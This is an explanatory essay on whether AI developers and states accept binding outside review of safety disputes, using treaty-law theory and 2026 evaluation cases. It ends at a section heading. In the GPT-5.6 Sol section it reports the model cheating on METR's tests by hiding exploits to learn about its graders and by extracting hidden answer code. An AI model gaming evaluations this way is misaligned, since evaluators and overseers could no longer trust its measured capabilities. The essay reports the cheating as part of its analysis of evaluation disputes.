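# Willingness of AI Developers and States to Accept Binding Third-Party Review of Safety Disputes

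## What does binding outside review of an AI safety dispute mean?

In binding third-party review, someone independent of the parties decides a dispute, and the parties must follow the decision. Courts do this for citizens, arbitrators for companies that have signed an arbitration clause, and a few international tribunals for states. AI safety disputes do occur, but binding review of them barely exists.

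AI safety disputes arise mostly over tests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into a company's network, or carrying out AI research without supervision. Both companies have written policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has promised particular safeguards. Outside organisations, including private nonprofits and government bodies, also run tests. When the company, the tester and the government interpret the results differently, the company usually makes the final decision, unless a government has legal powers and is willing to use them.

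The phrase "independent oversight" covers many arrangements that do not change who makes the final decision. An outsider may see confidential data, publish a critical report about it, and still have no say in whether the model goes on sale. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these arrangements comes from the study of treaties.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like an international arrangement is along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds actors, so that others can judge their conduct by the general rules and procedures of law. Precision is the degree to which the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which the actors have authorized third parties to implement, interpret and apply the rules,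 settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

Each dimension can be high while the others are low. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater is legally binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. Abbott and colleagues class the US–Soviet arms control treaties the same way. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, by contrast, is broadly worded and gives courts strong authority to interpret it. A company's safety policy could combine the dimensions in any of these ways. A developer might make very detailed promises, even legally binding ones, and remain the only judge of whether it had kept them.

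Vague wording gives discretion to whoever interprets it. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are weak, as they are in most of international relations, the actors subject to an imprecise rule mostly interpret it themselves. If a third party has the authority to interpret the rule, the imprecision increases that party's power instead. The United States wanted to avoid a broad delegation at the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, so it pressed for clear and specific definitions of every offence. A threshold worded as "substantially speeds up AI research" would let a company judge its own case if no outsider had authority to interpret it, and would give an outside reviewer a great deal of discretion if one did.

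For the settlement of disputes in particular, the same article has a scale that runs from no delegation to a great deal of it.

| Step, from low to high delegation | How the dispute ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political bargaining | The parties agree, or fail to | Ordinary diplomacy |
| Institutionalised bargaining | The parties agree within an established procedure | Talks in a standing forum |
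| Mediation and conciliation | The parties agree with an outsider's help | Mediation in the World Trade Organization |
| Non-binding arbitration | An outsider rules, and the parties may decline the ruling | The older GATT trade system |
| Binding arbitration | An outsider rules, and the parties must comply | The US–Iran Claims Tribunal |
| Courts with limited jurisdiction, access or authority | Judges rule, within limits on who may sue and over what | The International Court of Justice, open only to states |
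| Courts with general jurisdiction | Judges rule, private parties can sue, and the judges can supplement the rules | The European Court of Justice |

Review becomes binding at the fifth step. In both non-binding and binding arbitration, an outsider hears the arguments and gives a ruling, but before the fifth step each party can reject an answer it dislikes. From that step on, a party gives up some authority over its own decisions, which for a state is called a sovereignty cost.

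A ruling is binding if the parties are obliged to follow it, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could still ask whether delegation makes compliance more likely. A company that agreed to binding review, lost, and defied the ruling would be in breach of an obligation, unlike a company that ignored advice.

### Five powers that an outsider can hold

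Outsiders can be given at least five separate powers over an AI model: to inspect, to publish, to advise, to certify and to decide. An outsider can hold any of these powers without holding the next one on the list.

Inspection means access to the model, data about it, or the people who built it. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has had a fair amount of such access. When it reviewed part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, it received the draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff, may see more.

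Permission to publish findings is separate from permission to inspect, and the developer can restrict publication after the inspection has taken place. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, and that it made no redactions. A few weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning.

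Advice is an opinion that the recipient may disregard. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the February risk report adequately supported its conclusion on automated research. It listed faults in the analysis, including a survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse. Such strong criticism of a safety argument may cause embarrassment, but it is still advice.

A certifier attests that a developer or a model meets a standard. The certificate matters when someone else attaches a consequence to it. For example, a law may require one before a model can be sold, or an insurer may offer a lower premium in return for one. A certifier can then block the sale or the lower premium by refusing to certify, but only if the developer cannot find a more lenient certifier. Another body normally sets the standard, so a certifier has little room to rule on matters the standard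 doesn't cover.

Decision authority is the power to determine whether a model is trained further, released, restricted or withdrawn. OpenAI keeps this power inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published in July 2026 for a family of models, describes how the decision was made for biological and cyber risks. An internal report on safeguards informed the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the company then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. Four outside groups had tested the family's flagship model, but none had a vote in the decision.

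Abbott and colleagues rank comparable powers on a second scale, for making and implementing rules. Recommendations and confidential monitoring sit near the bottom, monitoring with publicity is one step higher, and binding regulations with central enforcement are at the top. This gives some reason to think that a reviewer who can publish findings has more power than one who can only examine the data privately, though still far less than one who can issue and enforce binding rules.

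The people who hold these powers go by names that are easy to confuse. An evaluator produces evidence: it runs the model on tasks and reports what happened. An auditor starts from a claim that somebody else has made, such as "our model stays below this threshold", and checks it against a standard or against the evidence offered for it. METR does both, evaluating models in some projects and reviewing companies' own risk reports in others. A regulator holds continuing public authority over a whole class of companies. It can usually open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, and it often writes some of the rules that it applies. An adjudicator waits for a dispute, hears both sides, and gives a decision with reasons that would hold for anyone else in the same position. (A mediator needs no such reasons and can broker whatever the two sides will accept.)

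A government body can act as an evaluator without being a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which it did because OpenAI gave it early access under a partnership. A regulator can be a poor adjudicator of its own disputes, since an agency that has already declared a model dangerous is a party to the dispute about whether it is.

### From a test to a dispute

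A capability evaluation turns a question about danger into a set of tasks. METR's "time horizon" is probably the best-known case, and the procedure is simple enough to follow from start to finish. METR assembles software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then connects the model to a harness, a program that lets the model run commands and see the results, and has it attempt the tasks. Software scores each attempt as a success or a failure. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR takes the success rates and fits a logistic curve to them. In its usual form the curve is

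P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that a person needs for the task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. Put t = h and the chance is one half. A horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model is estimated to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours. It does not mean that the model can run for ten hours, a misreading that eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against. A demand for greater reliability shortens the horizon a good deal: with b equal to 1, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is only a quarter of h.

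The fit needs tasks on both sides of h, some that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of the hard tasks running out. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the collection. The harness also affects the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later OpenAI model scored 62.7% on the benchmark with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

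People who disagree about results like these may be having any of four arguments, and they do not always notice which.

One kind of dispute is about validity, or whether the test measured what its makers meant it to measure. Such disputes can involve broken tasks, leaked answers or small samples. OpenAI revised its own tests of AI research ability in 2026 partly because one of them, OPQA, contained problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Witkin criticizes METR's time horizon measure on similar grounds, arguing that its tasks are contrived and that its scale is based on completion times from a small and biased sample of people.

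Another kind of dispute is over what a score implies outside the test, even when both sides accept the score. By the UK institute's count, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside, but noted that real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulation. Someone else could accept the same count and draw a milder or harsher conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the milder argument about time horizons in general, because data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks than extrapolations from the benchmark would predict.

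A dispute can also be about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as one involving Anthropic was in the autumn of 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

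The estimates in this dispute are close together. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

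More measurement might narrow that interval, but it would not settle whether 1.97 counts as two, whether the best estimate or the cautious end of the range should govern, or whether benchmark scores are the right kind of progress to count. Those are questions about how to read the policy, and Anthropic wrote the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had changed this threshold since its previous risk report. After METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish praised its independence and said the company would issue its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could say that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold, but Anthropic kept the authority to decide whether it had.

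The last kind of dispute is about what has to happen once a model has crossed a threshold. Rodriguez says Anthropic plans to have serious measures in place by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. Everyone could agree that the company had reached the threshold and still disagree about whether the measures were good enough, how soon they were due, and whether work should stop in the meantime.

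### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three scores

All four questions can arise from a single test, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, illustrates how they differ. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the model, its raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers), and the company's answers to a risk questionnaire. METR ran its usual software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

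METR counted it as cheating when the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon three ways.

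| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The spread is this wide because the upper end of the curve rests on very few tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and when METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks. METR declined to call any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

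Suppose OpenAI and METR had disagreed and sent the matter to a third party that had the transcripts, the scores and the power to bind them both.

Examining the data would settle much of the validity dispute. The third party could read the transcripts to establish whether the model extracted the hidden source code, and whether METR's detection had flagged legitimate attempts or missed illegitimate ones. It could then relabel the attempts and refit the curve. It could also determine whether the remaining data support any estimate at all, a statistical question with a fairly clear answer here. Technical specialists in other industries give binding answers to such questions through expert determination.

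Even when everybody agrees that an attempt was a cheat, the transcripts do not determine how to score it, because the three ways of scoring it measure different things. Counting it as a failure measures how long a task the model will complete within the rules. That may understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to succeed without it. Counting it as a success measures how often the model gets a passing grade by any means, but an exploit that fools a grader may accomplish nothing in a real job. Discarding it assumes that the cheated attempts were otherwise much like the rest, which is hard to believe if the model cheats most on tasks that are especially difficult to complete within the rules.

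METR already had a convention of counting cheating as failure, and OpenAI would have had trouble objecting to it. In PostTrainBench Lite, one of OpenAI's own tests of research ability, an AI judge looks for invalid strategies and gives a score of zero to any attempt it classes as cheating. The parties could probably have agreed on METR's rule easily in advance, and it would have made 11.3 hours the official result. But METR followed the rule and still did not trust the result. An advance agreement on scoring can settle which number counts but cannot make that number reliable, so the parties would also need a rule for what happens when the tester reports that the test has failed.

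The meaning of the cheating result is a more mixed case. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training for persistence, which could lead the model to keep going past the limits of the test. METR counted cheating, along with concealing misbehaviour, among the model's overt undesirable propensities. It took some comfort from how openly these showed, because that suggested OpenAI would also catch worse ones. METR suspects that prompts and the wording of task instructions affect the cheating rate, and a third-party reviewer could test this by changing the wording and running the tasks again. The reviewer would also want to know why the UK institute's cyber tests recorded attempted cheating in 12% of samples for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for its predecessor, a difference in the other direction.

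To assess how capable the model was overall, METR fell back on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That inference seems sensible, but another competent evaluator might have judged the same material differently. A third party could still settle the point, though its answer would bind the parties only because they had agreed beforehand to accept its judgement.

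No dispute over thresholds arose. METR did not believe that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI said that the model did not reach High, the level below. The two statements are compatible, but METR's does not confirm OpenAI's, because a model could reach High and still be well short of Critical.

Suppose a contract had set the threshold at a time horizon of 50 hours and specified nothing else. If cheating counts as failure, the model's estimate and the whole interval fall below the threshold. If cheating is discarded, the estimate is above the threshold, but the interval lies on both sides of it. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is far above the threshold. An adjudicator could choose among these results only by inventing the missing contract term, and the losing side would have a fair complaint.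 The contract needed to specify how to treat cheating, which harness to use, and whether the central estimate or one end of the interval decides.

The question of what must happen after a test depends least on the transcripts. If the test yields no trustworthy number, the parties could treat the model as over the threshold until someone shows otherwise, delay the release while METR fixes its tasks and reruns the test, or let the release go ahead. Each choice makes different people bear the risk of not knowing, and no amount of data from the failed test can settle who should bear it.

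The answer can come from a rule or a standard. Abbott and colleagues describe rules, like a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, as settling in advance what is forbidden, and standards, like a ban on reckless driving, as leaving the judgement to a court after the event. OpenAI and an evaluator could write a rule that blocks a model's release for 60 days if there is no robust result. Or they could adopt a standard under which the model stays unreleased until a named third party is satisfied that it is safe enough, and accept that party's decision. A standard copes better with surprises, such as a model that breaks its own test. It also requires much more trust, and Abbott and colleagues point out that willingness to delegate often depends on whether the rules look capable of constraining the delegate.

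OpenAI and METR had agreed on neither. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability".

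## Why do companies and governments resist giving outsiders the last word?

OpenAI and METR left open who would settle a disagreement between them, as states usually do. In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman (2002) surveyed 100 treaties registered with the United Nations and found that only 20 obliged the parties to take future disputes to a disinterested third party. Twelve of those 20 were bilateral investment treaties, under which a government that seizes a foreign firm's assets must pay compensation.

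International lawyers find the low number unremarkable, but it puzzles Guzman, who treats treaties as contracts. States sign a treaty hoping that the other side will comply, and a tribunal that publicly identifies violators should make compliance more likely at little expense.

### What a binding promise buys, and what it costs

Hard law (precise, binding obligations that a third party interprets) is attractive mainly because it makes promises credible. A developer that judges its own compliance has not committed itself to much. If someone else interprets the promise, the developer can break it only by openly defying a ruling. Governments, customers and rival developers can then rely on the promise, and they may offer something in return.

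Hard law also lowers transaction costs, the costs of reaching an agreement and keeping it running. Parties that have already agreed on who decides, on what evidence and by when do not have to bargain over procedure in every dispute. They can still negotiate, with a rough idea of how a tribunal would rule if they did not reach a settlement.

Any agreement meant to last for years will also be an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what happens in every circumstance. *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, a study by Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter of how international courts differ, draws on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal to explain that states set up adjudication under complexity and uncertainty, which make gaps in their contracts unavoidable. The imaginary 50-hour threshold with no rule about cheating had such a gap. Parties can close the gaps they foresee by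 drafting more carefully, but for the rest they need somebody with authority to supply the missing term later.

States hesitate to accept hard law partly because its exact terms take work to negotiate, but usually more because giving a third party the authority to make binding decisions reduces their sovereignty. At the least, a state may have to accept one ruling it would not have chosen. It loses more if the third party reads its mandate broadly and starts to decide matters the state thought it had kept for itself. Uncertainty makes a third party more useful, but it also means that the parties must accept in advance the answers to questions nobody has yet asked. Many states respond with softer law, such as vaguer terms, promises without legal force, or an adviser in place of a judge. Soft law is easier to agree on and leaves room to learn. The AI companies' safety policies look like a version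 of it.

Guzman argues, however, that a simple appeal to sovereignty does not explain why some treaties provide for a tribunal and others do not, since every treaty constrains a sovereign state. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, also point out that an international tribunal may exercise a power that no single state ever had, because no state could settle its dispute with another by its own authority. If a developer and a foreign government disagree about a model, neither can bind the other. With a tribunal, each would lose the freedom to ignore the other's view, which may matter a great deal but is less than the whole of its authority.

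### Penalties that nobody collects

Guzman rejects two common explanations for the missing clauses. The first is that states want to keep control, since diplomacy sets no precedent and lets a government walk away. But states can still negotiate when an agreement has a clause, and between 35 and 40 percent of the cases filed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) settled before a panel heard them. The second is that states fear losing. But a state that might lose a case might also win one, and a state with hundreds of agreements should care about its average result.

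His own explanation is that penalties for breaking a treaty usually do little to compensate the injured state. If a domestic court orders a company to pay a supplier $10 million, the supplier gains what the company loses. But when a tribunal finds that a state has broken a treaty, the usual penalty is damage to that state's reputation, which brings the injured state little benefit. Trade sanctions also normally hurt the country that imposes them. Each party deciding whether to sign therefore sees that it could lose if it is found at fault, without a matching gain if the other side is.

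Guzman builds a model of two states that decide whether to include a clause. If both are equally likely to commit a breach, his condition for including it simplifies to

qG + S > rR

Here q is how much the clause raises the chance that both states comply, and G is their joint gain when compliance replaces a breach. S is the reputation they earn just by agreeing to a clause, r is the chance that one of them breaches anyway, and R is the penalty for the state at fault.

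As a hypothetical example of the condition, suppose compliance is 80% likely without a clause and 90% likely with one, and let G = 50, S = 2 and R = 60. The left side is 7 and the right side is 6, so the states include the clause. Now suppose the matter is so important that the clause raises compliance only to 81%, and that G doubles because the stakes are higher. The left side falls to 3 and the right side rises to 11.4, so the states leave the clause out, even though they have more to gain from compliance.

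Guzman expects few tribunals in high-stakes agreements. A state with enough at stake will decide whether to comply for reasons that matter far more to it than its reputation, so a tribunal would add a penalty without changing what any state does. However, a heavier penalty can make a clause more attractive to states if it deters enough breaches.

The investment treaties fit the theory, since their remedy is money that one party pays the other. This is mild support at best, because the sample is small and investment treaties differ from military or environmental ones in much more than their remedies.

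Two states could avoid a ruling that hurts them both by settling first, but Guzman argues that settling can also hurt leaders politically. Voters may see a settlement as surrender, whereas a leader who loses before a tribunal can say he had no choice. States also find it awkward to pay each other cash.

The argument applies fairly directly to a finding that a developer broke its own safety policy, because such a finding would damage the developer and compensate nobody. The argument may also help explain reluctance to accept arrangements that stop short of a ruling. Guzman (2003) lists both monitoring and dispute resolution as devices that make a promise more credible by making it more damaging to break. An embedded evaluator makes a breach more likely to be discovered, even if the evaluator has no power to decide anything.

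### Who chooses the judge, who can sue, and who enforces

The size of the sovereignty cost depends on how the parties design the tribunal. Keohane and colleagues compare tribunals on three features. Independence is the extent to which adjudicators can reach a judgement free of the governments concerned, and it depends on who selects them, how long they serve, how much discretion they have and whether they have the money and staff to do the work. Access is about who can bring a case. Embeddedness is the extent to which a ruling takes effect without further action by the government that lost. These are their ratings of several bodies in 2000:

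| Body | Independence | Access | Embeddedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Justice | High | High | High |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Moderate to high | High | Moderate |
| WTO panels | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| International Court of Justice | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Panels under GATT, the older trade system | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low |
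| Permanent Court of Arbitration | Low to moderate | Low | Moderate |
| UN Security Council | Low | Low to moderate | Low |

A GATT ruling needed the consent of every member, including the state that had lost, so the loser could block it. The WTO moved the last word from the losing government to the panel by changing the voting rule, so that a panel's ruling stands unless every member votes to reverse it.

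The European Court of Justice shows why governments worry about going further. National courts send it questions of European law and then apply its answers, even against their own governments. Over four decades, its judges established that European law overrides national law, which the founding treaty does not state, and most of the member states' courts accepted this. Keohane and colleagues think that tribunals open to private parties tend to expand their authority in this way, because every new litigant gives the judges another chance to develop the law. A government or company aware of this history may well conclude that it cannot predict how much authority it is handing over.

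METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report would score low on all three features. The review depended on Anthropic giving access, Anthropic could have vetoed the result, and there was no ruling to enforce. An evaluator that relies on the developer for model access, computing power and answers to its questions is also less independent than people might assume from its reputation. A developer would readily accept review if it picked the reviewer, had to approve each referral and could decline to act on the outcome, but it would then have kept the last word.

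### Do parties need some control over the judge?

Posner and Yoo (2005) argue in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that this desire for control is healthy. They call a tribunal dependent if the parties appoint its members for one dispute and can decline to use them again. An independent tribunal has compulsory jurisdiction, and its members have fixed terms and protected salaries. According to Posner and Yoo, international lawyers usually believe that independence makes tribunals effective. They think it endangers cooperation, because independent judges may rule according to moral ideals or the interests of outsiders, and states will then stop using the tribunals.

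Posner and Yoo see a tribunal's job as supplying neutral information. Their example is the Chamizal Tract, land that both the United States and Mexico claimed. The Rio Grande formed part of the border between the two countries. By treaty, the border moved with the river if the river shifted slowly through erosion, and stayed where it was if the river jumped to a new channel. The river flooded in 1864, and nobody had good records of its earlier course. Posner and Yoo imagine each government with scientists who favour its claim. Either side might hide land records or old surveys that help the other. A neutral panel can hear both sets of experts, demand the documents and hire its own scientists, so its estimate should be better than either side's.

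The case closely resembles a contested evaluation result, but its outcome fits the theory poorly. In 1911 the arbitrators divided the tract, and the United States rejected the award, saying the panel had disobeyed its instructions. It did so even though the question was narrow and largely factual and the panel had been set up to decide it.

Posner and Yoo accept that independent judges work well inside a country. A domestic court has an executive that can enforce its judgements and a legislature that can change the law if the judges go wrong. International courts have neither, so control over appointments is one of the few protections states have left.

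Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that Posner and Yoo attack a position nobody holds. Helfer and Slaughter's earlier work listed 13 factors behind the success of Europe's two main courts, and independence was only one of them. They also object to the evidence. Posner and Yoo's sample leans towards tribunals that only states can use, and their analysis leaves out access for private parties and links to domestic politics, which earlier research had found to matter at least as much. Even in Posner and Yoo's own table, the three bodies that scored highest on both independence and effectiveness were the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO's Appellate Body. (Posner and Yoo attribute the European successes to Europe's political and economic unification.)

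Helfer and Slaughter's alternative is "constrained independence". States appoint judges they cannot direct, because a promise is more credible when its maker does not control the person who enforces it. States then limit the judges by other means, including the wording of the mandate, political pressure before and after a ruling, and the professional norms judges share.

The behaviour of states partly supports both sides. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Do States Create New International Courts and Tribunals?* (2006), states had set up more than a dozen new courts and tribunals in about fifteen years, and were accepting their jurisdiction and using them more. This is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to independent judges. But states can also create a procedure and then avoid it. Stiller, Milewicz and Snidal (2025), in *Friendship and Trade Agreements*, observe that the dispute procedures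 in preferential trade agreements have become increasingly sophisticated, yet very few trade disputes are directly resolved through them. The Appellate Body, one of Helfer and Slaughter's best examples, could no longer hear appeals after December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Helfer and Slaughter seem to explain better why states create independent tribunals, but Posner and Yoo were right that a powerful state may stop cooperating with a tribunal it cannot control.

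Neither theory offers much support for letting a developer appoint its own reviewer. In the traditional arbitration that Posner and Yoo describe, each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third, so the panel depends on both sides equally. When an evaluator depends only on the developer's goodwill, the other side has little reason to treat its findings as neutral.

### From states to AI companies

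The works discussed above are about states, but AI companies face their own versions of the same problems, starting with disclosure. To decide whether a safeguard works, a reviewer may need to see how it works, along with training methods, unreleased results and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company has to disclose this material even if it wins the dispute. Anyone who sees it could leak it, and the same reviewer may work for several competitors. Developers negotiate for redaction rights partly for this reason, but redaction keeps secrets only from the public, since the reviewer has already seen them.

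A delay can hurt a developer as much as losing the dispute. A leading model loses commercial value quickly because competitors release their own within months, so a 60-day block could use up much of a company's lead even if the reviewer then cleared the model. The lost customers go to a rival that has no part in the review. In Guzman's terms, this is another penalty that the other party to the agreement never collects. The developer's position would be different if all the leading developers had accepted the same review, since each could then expect to gain from the others' delays as well as lose from its own.

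A ruling against the company also leaves a written record. Injured users, investors or a regulator might cite it as evidence that the company knew about a danger, and a court might order the company to hand over material it prepared for the reviewer. A favourable ruling could help the company show that it took reasonable care. Which effect is larger depends on the law and on how likely the company thinks it is to lose.

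Reviewers will block some safe models and clear some unsafe ones. The company bears most of the loss when a safe model is blocked, but much of the harm from clearing an unsafe one falls on other people.

A developer may also doubt that an outsider knows enough to overrule it. Its staff have followed the model through training, while the outside team may have had it for only a few weeks. This is often a reasonable claim about who knows the model best, but it is a weaker argument against review. Posner and Yoo's panel needed to hear both sides and see the documents, not to start out knowing more about the river than the two governments did. If a developer withholds the documents, the reviewer will know less, but that is a reason to improve access. Some disputes, such as whether 1.97 counted as two under Anthropic's policy, do not depend on knowledge of the model at all.

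Unlike a state, which can usually refuse to appear before a tribunal, a company cannot refuse the jurisdiction of the courts where it does business, and a legislature can impose a regulator on it without its consent. So a company never had the last word in the sense that a state has it. It has discretion until somebody with a legal claim or a statutory power challenges it, and a safety policy that the company wrote for itself may give nobody such a claim. A company that resists binding review is resisting an additional judge, probably a quicker and more specialized one than the courts it already answers to.

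As a result, several of the arguments about states lose force. Companies routinely pay damages, so a developer and a large customer could agree on a penalty that moves money between them, reducing the joint loss that Guzman describes. Courts enforce arbitration awards, so a private reviewer would have the embeddedness that most international tribunals lack. A legislature could also correct reviewers who strayed, which removes much of Posner and Yoo's objection to independence. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, and most of the victims would have no contract with the developer. The theory of states still applies without adjustment when two governments are arguing about a model.

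### An illustrative calculation

The costs can go into a simple inequality. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real company. A party accepts review if

B > pL + d

where B is the benefit of accepting, such as a contract or a regulator's trust, p is the chance of an adverse ruling, L is the loss from obeying one, and d is the cost of disclosure.

Suppose that 5% of models are unsafe, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the unsafe ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are unsafe, and the reviewer catches 45 of them. The other 950 are safe, and the reviewer wrongly flags 95. That makes 140 adverse rulings, so p is 14%. Of those rulings, 95, or about 68%, are wrong, even though the reviewer is right about 90% of each kind of model, because safe models are so much more common.

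Suppose a company gains B = 30 from accepting review, review has a fixed cost of d = 5, and the chance of an adverse ruling is 14%. If obeying an adverse ruling would cost the company 100, the expected cost of review is 14 + 5 = 19, so it accepts. If the model is a flagship and obeying would cost 400, the expected cost is 56 + 5 = 61, so it refuses. The company accepts review only when obeying an adverse ruling would cost less than about 179.

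Now suppose that the parties refer only contested cases, and that 40% of the models in those cases are unsafe.

| | All models reviewed | Only contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of an adverse ruling (p) | 14% | 42% |
| Share of adverse rulings that are wrong | about 68% | about 14% |
| Unsafe share of the models cleared | about 0.6% | about 7% |
| Expected cost of review if L = 100 | 19 | 47 |
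| Company's choice if B = 30 | Accept | Refuse |

Adverse rulings are far more trustworthy in contested cases, yet the company now refuses review when an adverse ruling would mean a loss of 100. It bears that loss whether the ruling is right or wrong, so it cares about how often it will lose. In contested cases it loses three times as often, mostly because it is more often at fault.

The reviewer's error rates are the same in both columns, and only the mix of cases differs. But improving the reviewer can have the same effect. If a weaker reviewer catches only 40% of unsafe models in contested cases and still flags 10% of safe ones, p is 22%, the expected cost is 27, and the company accepts. If detection rises to 90%, the expected cost returns to 47 and the company refuses. Fewer false alarms have the opposite effect. If the reviewer looks at all models and wrongly flags only 1% of the safe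 ones, p falls to about 5.5%, and the company accepts even for the flagship, at an expected cost of about 27.

Greater accuracy may therefore attract or deter a developer, depending on which errors the reviewer stops making and what the developer privately believes about its own model. A developer that is sure its model is safe wants fewer false alarms, while one that suspects a problem is better off with a reviewer who misses things. In Guzman's model, too, a tribunal's mistakes help the party that is more often at fault and hurt the other. Guzman nevertheless concludes that accuracy makes dispute clauses more likely overall. Both parties have to consent, so the one that mistakes would hurt can refuse, and an unreliable tribunal also does less to deter breaches.

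The inequality describes one party's choice, and its least realistic assumption is probably that B is fixed. Clearance lowers the chance that a contested model is unsafe from 40% to about 7%, and the chance that an ordinary model is unsafe from 5% to under 1%. A government or a customer might therefore value clearance of a contested model much more than clearance of an ordinary one, and if B rose above 47, the company would accept binding review.

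The calculation also uses the same loss for a correct ruling against the company as for a mistaken one, which overstates the cost of review for a company that would have to pay for the harm its model caused. Suppose that stopping an unsafe release saves the company 60 in damages. A correct adverse ruling then costs it 40, while a mistaken one still costs 100. The expected cost of review in contested cases falls from 47 to about 25, and the company accepts review. If the people harmed could not recover anything from the company, the expected cost would stay at 47 and the company would refuse.

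## Does resistance grow when a dispute touches a state's core powers?

The company in that calculation accepted review of an ordinary model and refused it for a flagship, where losing would have cost four times as much. Political scientists commonly expect states to behave similarly, because they think sovereignty costs are lowest in technical matters, such as which taxes a treaty covers, and highest in national security. A government can usually tolerate losing a case about import duties, but if it obeys a mistaken ruling about its weapons, it may have no chance to correct the mistake.

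If resistance grows when a dispute touches a state's core powers, security treaties should contain fewer dispute clauses than other treaties, and states that accept a court's general authority should exclude military matters from it. States have excluded military matters many times, but the evidence from dispute clauses is less clear.

### A random sample of treaties

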